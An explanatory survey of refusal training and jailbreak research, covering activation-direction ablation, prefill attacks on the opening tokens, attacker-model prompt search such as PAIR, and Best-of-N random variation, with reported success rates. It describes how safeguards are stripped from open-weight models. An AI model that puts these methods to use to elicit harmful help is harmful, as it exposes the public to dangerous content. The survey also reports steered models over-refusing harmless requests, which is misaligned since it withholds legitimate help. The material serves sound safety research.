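# Refusal Training Under Black-Box and White-Box Jailbreak Attacks

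## What refusal training does and what an attacker can reach

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help building a bomb or breaking into a bank's computers. Developers do it after pretraining, when the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and acquires dangerous knowledge in the process. Refusal training mostly leaves that knowledge in place and changes how the model responds when someone asks for it.

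A jailbreak is an attack that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Researchers classify jailbreaks by what the attacker can access. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs, as any chatbot customer can. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights (the billions of numbers adjusted during training), its activations or its gradients. Many current models resist a good number of black-box attacks but still fail when the attacker has white-box access.

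### From request to answer

Software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers that represents it. Each layer in a stack then computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and those of the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are called activations. By the later layers, the activation for a word such as "shoot" reflects whether the sentence is about a camera or a gun.

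The model uses the last token's final activation to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. For a sense of scale, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, 52 layers and 501 billion weights. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights.

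Given a request for bomb-making instructions, a refusal-trained model might assign a probability of 0.97 to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", and 0.01 to "Sure" (the figures are invented). The first token strongly affects the rest of the answer because the model computes every later token from the request and the answer so far. An answer that begins with "Sure" tends to go on to comply.

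A gradient measures how much a result would change if each number used to compute it changed slightly. Suppose that raising one number in an embedding by 0.001 would increase the probability of "Sure" from 0.0100 to 0.0102. The gradient for that number is 0.0002 divided by 0.001, or 0.2, and because it is positive, raising the number makes "Sure" more likely. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds the gradient for every number in a single backward pass through the network. Developers compute gradients with respect to the weights to train the model. An attacker who has the weights can run the same algorithm with respect to the input to find which changes to a prompt look most likely to produce a harmful answer.

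### How developers train refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful requests with suitable refusals, mix these pairs with ordinary requests and helpful answers, and adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to produce the target answer to each request. Formally, training minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request and yₜ is the t-th token of the target answer.

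*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing experiments that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2023, gives the rule of thumb that a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Avoiding over-refusal, in which the model also turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, is harder. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) expresses the trade-off by weighting the loss for harmful requests by α and the loss for benign ones by 1 − α. A larger α makes the model safer but may make it less useful.

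Supervised examples show the model only what it should write. Preference training adds what it should avoid. In the original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts those comparisons, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. *RISA* (2026) traces this line of work through InstructGPT, which combined it with supervised demonstrations, to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. DPO works on triples of a request x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. For safety, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains, the chosen answer can be a refusal and the rejected one the harmful text itself. The loss on each triple is

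−log σ( β [ log π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref a frozen reference copy, σ the logistic function and β a constant that sets the strength of the preference signal. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability, relative to the reference copy, over the harmful answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and a judge, often another language model, scores them. Reflection AI combined this with supervised training for Beam. A model first received the company's safety policy with each request and wrote several answers with chains of reasoning. A judge threw out those that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones, and a second model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The company then trained on these examples without the policy in the prompt,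 so the model had to work from principles it had learned. A reinforcement-learning stage followed, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. The judge passed responses that refused or changed course on harmful tasks and responses that answered harmless ones.

Reflection AI found the same trade-off when reinforcement learning improved refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Later merging this safety-trained model with a more capable one reversed most of the loss in compliance and about half of the gain in refusal. In the company's own tests, the released Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

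Another weakness of training a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse is that its decision can depend on wording, which every attacker controls. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's refusal-trained model o3 two versions of a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics, both asking for the same information. The model fully answered the version in neutral engineering language and refused the one whose wording hinted at bad intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore based the reward on the answer instead of the request, multiplying a helpfulness score between 0 and 1 by a safety score. A dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, while a refusal that offers good alternatives can still get a fair amount. Yuan and colleagues report that this improved safety on ambiguous requests and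 left it about the same on openly malicious ones.

### Levels of access

Five levels of access matter for jailbreaks.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read answers | Every user of a hosted model |
| Output probabilities, or control of how the answer begins | See how likely each token was, or write the answer's first words | Users of some hosted models; anyone with the weights |
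| Reading internals | Inspect weights and activations, compute gradients | Anyone with the weights |
| Altering embeddings or activations | Change the model's vectors while it runs | Anyone with the weights |
| Altering weights | Change the model for good, for example by fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights; some customers of hosted fine-tuning services |

Researchers define these labels differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) counts output probabilities as black-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts them in an intermediate "grey-box" class, together with limited access to embeddings and activations. It is therefore safer to describe an attack by what the attacker can do than by its label.

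The second level of access helps an attacker much more than text alone. With only text, an attacker learns little from a failed attempt beyond the fact that the model refused. With probabilities, the attacker can see that a new wording has raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.010 to 0.013 and keep revising the prompt in the same direction. Control over the opening of the response is more direct still. The attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Anthropic and others call this feature prefill, and it has ordinary uses, such as forcing a particular output format.

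Some hosted services have closed these routes on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefill and return an error if a request uses it. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed token log-probabilities as unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure, and users in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote a similar error for the GPT-5 series. Hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them, is also becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027.

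Even professional testers often get little more access than an ordinary customer. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that AI companies often restricted outside evaluators to black-box access and gave them days rather than weeks to work.

Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model has all five levels. No provider can reject the prefill, watch the queries or close the account. The practical limit is hardware. Beam's weights take up roughly 500 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so running the model requires a server, which people can rent. Downloaded weights may also help an attacker against hosted models. Under the definition in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a black-box attacker may develop a prompt on a surrogate model and then try it on the real target. When that works, researchers call it transfer.

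### Reading internals and altering them

White-box access covers two different activities. One is white-box prompt search, in which the attacker uses gradients or activations to find a text prompt that works, without changing the model. This speeds up the search. A vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰³ strings of just 20 tokens, and gradients give some indication of where to look. Anyone could type the resulting prompt into the same model through a chat window, and a black-box attacker with enough patience or luck could have found it too.

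Internal perturbation directly changes the embeddings or activations while the model runs, which allows attacks that may be impossible to reproduce with text. The vocabulary has 152,000 embeddings, each a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An attacker who can write to the embeddings can use any point in that space, including points that correspond to no token. Write access to the activations gives the attacker the same freedom there. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, write the basic operation as h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is a chosen direction (here the refusal direction, which tracks whether the model is going to refuse) and α is the strength of the push. A negative α steers the model towards compliance. The attacker doesn't need a prompt that would produce the same h′, and whether one exists is usually unknown.

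A successful prompt search exposes a weakness that users of a hosted copy could exploit immediately. A successful perturbation shows that the harmful answer can still be obtained from the weights, which is a serious concern if the weights are public and much less of one if they are kept on a company's servers. Weight tampering makes a lasting change to the weights, so the attacker does the work once and can then pass the altered model on to people with no technical skill.

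Researchers had reason to expect gradient attacks to be very effective against language models, because such attacks had worked for a decade against image classifiers, the programs that label a photograph as a cat or a stop sign. An attacker would compute the gradient with respect to the pixels and alter the picture slightly until the classifier got it wrong. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, and that gradient algorithms needing little compute broke them far more effectively than any human could. Researchers then treated jailbreaks as the same problem and built gradient attacks for language models. These worked on undefended models and weak defences, but they were slow, fiddly and took a lot of compute, and experts writing prompts by hand routinely did better. Part of the difficulty is that a gradient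 is only reliable for small steps. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts and still make a valid picture, but replacing one token with another is a jump. An attacker who alters embeddings directly can take small steps again.

### Attack success rate

Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. Suppose a test contains 200 harmful requests. Sent unchanged, they produce 4 harmful answers, or 2%. The attacker then rewrites all 200, and the judge marks 58 answers as harmful, so the attack success rate is 29%. In the formal definition that Xu and colleagues use, the judge compares the answer with the original request and never sees the rewritten one, because a rewrite that disguises the request well may also fool the judge. They also warn that a single rate doesn't show whether an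 attack works again on a second run or whether it works on other models.

Nguyen and colleagues used the measure to compare training methods. They trained the base versions of three models, each with 8 or 9 billion weights, in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and a form of preference training. They then tested the models on two collections of jailbreak prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The results for Google's Gemma-2-9B follow.

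| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Preference training gave the lowest attack success rates on all three models, though on Qwen3-8B its lead over reasoning on StrongREJECT was too small to be meaningful. It also made the models refuse about a third of the harmless prompts. Gemma was the only model that almost never refused harmless prompts after training with reasoning; Llama-3.1-8B refused 42.8% of them. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because preference training needs pairs of answers and so used a different set of prompts. Without any of this training, the base model gave harmful answers only 59% and 72% of the time, so the training's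 effect should be measured from those rates rather than from 100%.

These figures all come from attacks that used fixed text prompts. Gemma's 0.0% was measured against attackers who had the lowest level of access and could not adapt to the model.

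## How refusal is represented and why it can be switched off

Refusal training leaves most of a model's dangerous knowledge in place, and the change it makes can be small. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) describes an early study by Lee and colleagues of a model trained with DPO to avoid toxic language. The model had learned only a small offset, spread over its layers, that kept it away from toxic answers. The toxic knowledge was still there, and the researchers could bring it out again by changing the activations.

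A model's refusal of harmful requests depends heavily on one or a few directions in its activation space and on the first few tokens of its response. An attacker who can interfere with either can often get the model to answer, because the rest of the model works as before.

### The refusal direction

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space, so that moving an activation along the direction makes the concept more or less present. To find the direction for refusal, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They record the activation h at the same layer and token position each time, average each set, and subtract:

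r = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

Averaging the activations across harmful prompts removes most of the differences between them, such as topic, and keeps what they have in common. Researchers usually take the activations from the formatting tokens that follow the user's request. At that point, the model has processed the whole request and is about to generate its answer.

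With r in hand, they can change the model's behaviour in two ways. Adding the direction moves every activation by the same amount:

h′ = h + r

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and the dot product r̂ · h measures how far h extends along r̂.

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give (4, 4) and (6, 2), with a mean of (5, 3). Two harmless prompts give (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a mean of (1, 0). The refusal direction r is then (4, 3), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). For the harmful prompt at (6, 2), r̂ · h is 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. Ablation subtracts 6 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (1.2, −1.6), which has no component along r̂. The component at right angles to r̂ is unchanged, so any information stored there, such as what the request is about, survives.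 Adding r to the harmless prompt at (1, 0.5) gives (5, 3.5), whose component along r̂ is 6.1, so by this measure the harmless prompt now looks like a harmful one.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with both adding and ablating a direction in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate direction at every layer and at every formatting token after the request. They tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusal when ablated and caused it when added, while changing little else. They added the direction at a single layer but ablated it at every layer and every token, so that later layers could not reintroduce it.

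Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal rates, and the models wrote harmful answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

The models lost little else. After Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights, Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Only TruthfulQA scores dropped consistently, and the same model's score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. Many TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models learn to refuse. These benchmarks measure general ability,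 so the models' harmful answers are more direct evidence that dangerous knowledge remains.

The "refusal direction" is named for how changing it affects refusal. Arditi and colleagues point out that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger, since the calculation compares harmful prompts with harmless ones and models refuse most harmful prompts. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the tokens of the request and the second at the formatting tokens after it. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while it answers.

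Arditi and colleagues also warned that their finding might not hold for larger or newer models. The finding has held for at least some newer ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in nearly the same way, by comparing prompts the models refused with prompts they answered, and checks it with addition and ablation. But both models are small, and only the companies that own closed models can run this test on them.

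### One direction or several

Refusal could have more than one direction, even though removing a single direction stops it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for others by learning directions instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and used gradient descent to optimize it for three goals: ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful prompts, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it on harmless prompts should leave the output unchanged.

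Ablating the learned directions stopped refusal as well as ablating the averaged ones, and it damaged the model's other behavior less. Ablating the averaged direction cut the TruthfulQA score of Qwen 2.5 14B from 70.8% to 63.3%, while ablating the learned direction cut it only to 67.9%. The averaged direction had evidently included some components unrelated to refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for cones, which are regions containing infinitely many refusal directions. Each cone is defined by N vectors b₁ … b_N at right angles to each other, such that every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N with no negative λ also controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked badly, and this happened faster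 in small models. One plausible reason is that small models have smaller activations, with 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 compared with 5,120 in the 14B version.

The directions in a cone could still all reflect one mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can interact, because ablating one at an early layer changes what every later layer computes. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating a learned direction weakened the averaged one in later layers, although the two were perpendicular. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other as strong as before at every layer. Several directions met this stricter test. Ablating each new one stopped refusal less effectively than ablating those before it, but on Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together worked better than ablating the averaged direction. Ablating several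 averaged directions from different layers did not produce this improvement.

That additive effect is the best evidence that refusal has separate parts, though it comes from one model with 2 billion parameters. The method may also miss some parts, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions to produce the same target answers.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation for why a single direction worked so well in 13 models. It compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, and because the request is too vague. Each category has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper proposes that this happens because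 all the categories share a core set of features, while features specific to each category shape the style of the refusal. Its ablation experiments show that some components of refusal remain after one direction is removed.

Treating refusal as a single direction therefore works well for stopping a model from refusing, but it describes poorly how the model represents refusal. Refusal that relied equally on many directions would be harder to remove, and some developers of defences try to train models that way.

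### What different jailbreaks have in common

Ablating a direction requires access to the activations, but some text prompts have a similar effect without it. Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply when an attacker appends it to a request. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Activation along the refusal direction was strong for the requests alone and stayed strong with the random string, but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix.

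Part of the cause lies in the attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request. When the suffix was present, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. This result comes from one suffix on one small model, so it shows only one way a prompt can suppress refusal.

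Ball and colleagues asked whether jailbreaks that look very different work in similar ways. They tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful prompts on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The types included role-play as an amoral character, rules about the style of the answer, requests cut into pieces, requests hidden among other writing tasks, and gibberish suffixes. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it.

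They then subtracted each vector from the activations while the model processed 20 previously successful jailbreaks of each type. If each type worked in its own way, a vector made from role-play prompts should have little effect on jailbreaks that use gibberish suffixes. In a second test, they added the vectors to the activations on plain harmful requests to see whether this could cause a jailbreak. Both tests used a random vector of the same length as a control.

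| Model | Success after subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a random vector | Success after adding a jailbreak vector | After adding a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13.1% | 66.2% | 34.3–82.9% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–13.9% | 56.5% | 42.9–88.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61.3% | 27.1–92.9% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0–10.7% | 71.4% | 41.4–68.6% | 18.6% |

The ranges cover vectors from different jailbreak types, with each vector's result averaged over all the jailbreak types it was tested on. Before subtraction, the success rate was 100% by design. Subtracting the gibberish-suffix vector cut it to zero on all three models for which Ball and colleagues built one, even though those suffixes share no meaning with the other prompts or with one another. As a control, random noise stopped roughly 30% to 45% of the jailbreaks, sometimes by making the answer incoherent.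 The jailbreak vectors stopped far more and mostly produced a clear refusal. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) conclude in the published version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism.

It is less certain what that mechanism is. Ball and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful. Most successful jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal at the end of the request, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. But the size of the reduction didn't predict success. In Qwen1.5 14B, role-play as an evil confidant succeeded on 96.9% of requests with a fairly small reduction. Hiding the request among poems caused one of the largest reductions but succeeded on only 29.8%.

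Ball and colleagues may partly have measured refusal itself, because they read the signal at the token that marks the end of the request, where Arditi and colleagues had found the decision to refuse. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the request instead, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. This fits the distinction that Zhao and colleagues drew between harmfulness and refusal. It also fits an older finding by Zou and colleagues that Vicuna could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones during two kinds of successful jailbreak. Most likely, many jailbreaks break the link between recognising harm and refusing, and some also weaken the recognition.

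A shared mechanism would also help explain transfer between models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) found that how well suffixes transfer depends on how strongly a prompt activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the activation away from that direction, and how far it shifts the activation at right angles to it. Similarity in meaning between prompts was only weakly related to transfer.

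### The first few tokens

Refusal is also concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models. Given harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

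Refusal depends heavily on these stock openings. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. The same change reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write such a sentence rarely go on to give the instructions, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining. A developer can therefore make a base model look safe just by making it likely to begin with a refusal.

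To find out whether real safety training does this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and measured, token by token, how far each chat model's predictions had moved from those of its base model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that for the first token the chat model gives 0.97 to "I", 0.01 to "Sure" and 0.02 to everything else, while the base model gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The divergence is about 1.05. If 20 tokens later the chat model gives 0.60 and 0.40 to the two plausible next words and the base model gives 0.55 and 0.45, it is about 0.005, and the two models will write almost the same thing. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in both Llama and Gemma, with a much higher divergence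 at the first few tokens than later on.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than how to refuse at the start of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the example refusals begin at the first word, because people don't naturally write half a set of bomb-making instructions and then decline to finish. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so once nearly all its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, training can rarely penalise what follows a harmful opening.

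An attacker who controls the opening can exploit this. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the first tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. More than two years later, a far stronger model had the same weakness. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight model for FAR.AI, a research organisation. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when they also wrote the opening of its answer.

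Struppek and colleagues used the same short text every time, so new requests took no extra effort. The attack worked in every threat domain they tested. Their 99.4% is the highest rate they obtained rather than an average, but even a much lower rate would make 0.3% a poor guide to how the model will behave for someone who has its weights. The attack needs only prefill, not gradients or changes to the activations.

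Training can push refusal deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training examples in stages, and measures how strongly each method suppresses every token of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilled openings better. Standard DPO still had some effect beyond the opening.

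A model can also still represent the harm when it is deep into a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the formatting tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examines the activations there. A linear classifier on these activations can separate harmful from harmless answers, and the separation becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens, and the model makes little use of the information while writing.

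### Why refusal might collapse into one direction

The stock openings and the single direction may have the same origin. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that teaching a model to start every refusal with the same word pushes all its activations in the same direction.

The argument starts from the gradient for the first token of a refusal. The model computes a token's logit largely as the dot product of the final activation with an output vector w for that token. If the training example begins with token t, the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation is

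g = Σ p(v) w_v − w_t

where the sum is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Training moves against the gradient, and so towards w_t. If all the refusals start with "I", every harmful prompt pulls its activation towards the vector for "I". If they start with different words, the pulls point in different directions.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix that has one row per training example. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when all the rows lie along one line and rises as they spread evenly over more dimensions. If the matrix records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. For 80 refusals, it is 1 if they all begin with "I" and 16 if they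 are spread evenly over 16 first tokens.

Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The differences between harmful activations and the harmless average had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, although 60 was possible with 60 harmful prompts per dataset. The activation changes caused by a small refusal-training step had a similar stable rank and lay partly along the same directions. The match was incomplete, especially in the middle layers, so first-token training probably explains only part of the refusal direction's structure.

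In a more direct experiment, Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answered and trained copies of it to refuse them. All copies used the same questions, but their refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. To keep the starting points comparable, Labunets stopped training each copy once it refused at least 60% of the questions, and then ablated the refusal direction. The more varied the openings, the higher the stable rank and the less refusal the ablation removed.

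This experiment supports a causal link in OLMo-2-1B but provides little evidence about other models. OLMo-2-1B has about one five-hundredth as many weights as Beam, and the larger Qwen models that Wollschläger and colleagues examined could support more refusal directions than the smaller ones. The experiment used few prompts, all in English. Labunets trained only on the first token of each refusal, one example at a time, whereas developers train on whole answers in large mixed batches and then add preference training and reinforcement learning. Labunets also computed each direction from the same prompts used to test the attack, which gave the ablation an advantage.

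Even if the effect holds in large models, an attacker could ablate several directions instead of one, which Labunets didn't test. Varied refusal openings would also offer no obvious protection against someone who writes the opening of the answer, since this skips the tokens that were varied. Labunets doesn't expect variety alone to be a complete defence, but trying it at a larger scale would take little work, because a developer would only have to reword the refusals in the training data.

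## Searching for a jailbreak prompt with and without gradients

Black-box and white-box prompt search look for the same thing: a piece of text that makes the unmodified model give a harmful answer. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the task as

find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the model's answer to P

The judge returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. Against a well-trained model, nearly every prompt scores 0, and a 0 doesn't show whether the prompt came close, so the hard part is deciding what to try next. Search methods differ mainly in what other information they use from a failed attempt.

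### Human testers and attacker models

A human tester reads the refusal, guesses what triggered it and rewords the request, which can be quick. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) took the requests on which their automated attack had failed against GPT-3.5 and gave one of their team 30 seconds to reword each. Nearly all the reworded requests worked, but they still contained the automatically generated text, so the result is evidence for the combined method, not for human rewording alone.

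Chao and colleagues developed Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which uses a second language model as the tester. This attacker model receives instructions that specify what harmful content to obtain and suggest a general approach, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, assesses what it has tried so far, and writes a new prompt.

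The attacker model gets most of its useful feedback from the target's answer. If the target refuses because of a dangerous chemical, the prompt needs a different revision than if it refuses because of the role-play. The attacker keeps the whole conversation history, but the target receives each prompt without the earlier ones, so it can't detect repeated requests for the same thing.

Chao and colleagues ran many short conversations in parallel because this generally worked better than a few long ones. PAIR could send at most 90 prompts per request. Successful attacks took 10 prompts on average against the open model Vicuna-13B and about 24 against GPT-4. In the same comparison, the gradient method described below was allowed around 256,000 per request. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a gradient attacker tests prompts privately on a downloaded model, whereas PAIR's prompts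 may go to a company that can log them and close the account. PAIR also needs a target that sometimes complies. It succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama-2 and on none to Claude 2.1.

Attacker models have since become more capable. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, reasoning models received instructions in a system prompt, then planned and carried out jailbreaks with no further supervision. The overall success rate across all combinations of attacker and target was 97.14%.

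PAIR's attacker model doesn't learn from one request to the next because its weights stay fixed, whereas reinforcement learning updates them. *TrailBlazer* (2026) describes the general scheme as a series of decisions in which each action edits the prompt and the reward reflects whether the jailbreak worked. In their version, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker model the target's output and a score, had it propose a new prompt, and updated its weights across many such sessions.

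An attacker model learns nothing if every attempt earns a reward of 0, so designers look for richer feedback. *TrailBlazer* also shows the attacker model the record of earlier attempts and learns which of them to give weight to. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, reward the attacker model for raising the likelihood of the target behaviour, which gives it partial credit for near misses. They also train it in rounds, each meant to find prompts that earlier rounds missed, and report success on 100% of the harmful behaviours in AdvBench, a standard test set. Measuring likelihood requires output probabilities, so an attacker who sees only text can't use this reward. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, point out that researchers still don't fully understand why reinforcement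 learning works for jailbreaking.

### Repeated random variation

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes Best-of-N, a method that uses almost no feedback. A program makes small random changes to a request's spelling and capitalisation while keeping it readable, sends each version to the target model, and stops at the first harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests when each was sent once, unchanged, to 41% within 100 altered versions, and to 78% within 10,000.

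A simple calculation shows why persistence pays. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, 100 tries all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. With 500 tries, the chance of at least one success is above 99%.

In practice, repeated jailbreak attempts aren't independent, partly because the same prompt tends to get the same answer. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so a hundred attempts with the same prompt amount to little more than one. Hughes and colleagues found that resending plain requests 500 times at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate. Randomly changing the prompt restores some variety, and it helps even when the model already samples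 at random. At temperature 1, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for resending the request unchanged.

The second reason is that some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that half of all requests have a 2% chance per try and the other half have no chance at all. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries per request now succeed on only about 43% of requests. After 100 failures on one request, that request is probably one of the impossible ones, and the chance that the next try works has dropped from 1% to about 0.2%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore treat tries as independent only given the specific request's chance of success.

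This difference between requests explains a pattern in the Best-of-N results. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate over a whole set of requests roughly followed a power law in the number of tries N:

−log(success rate) = a N⁻ᵇ

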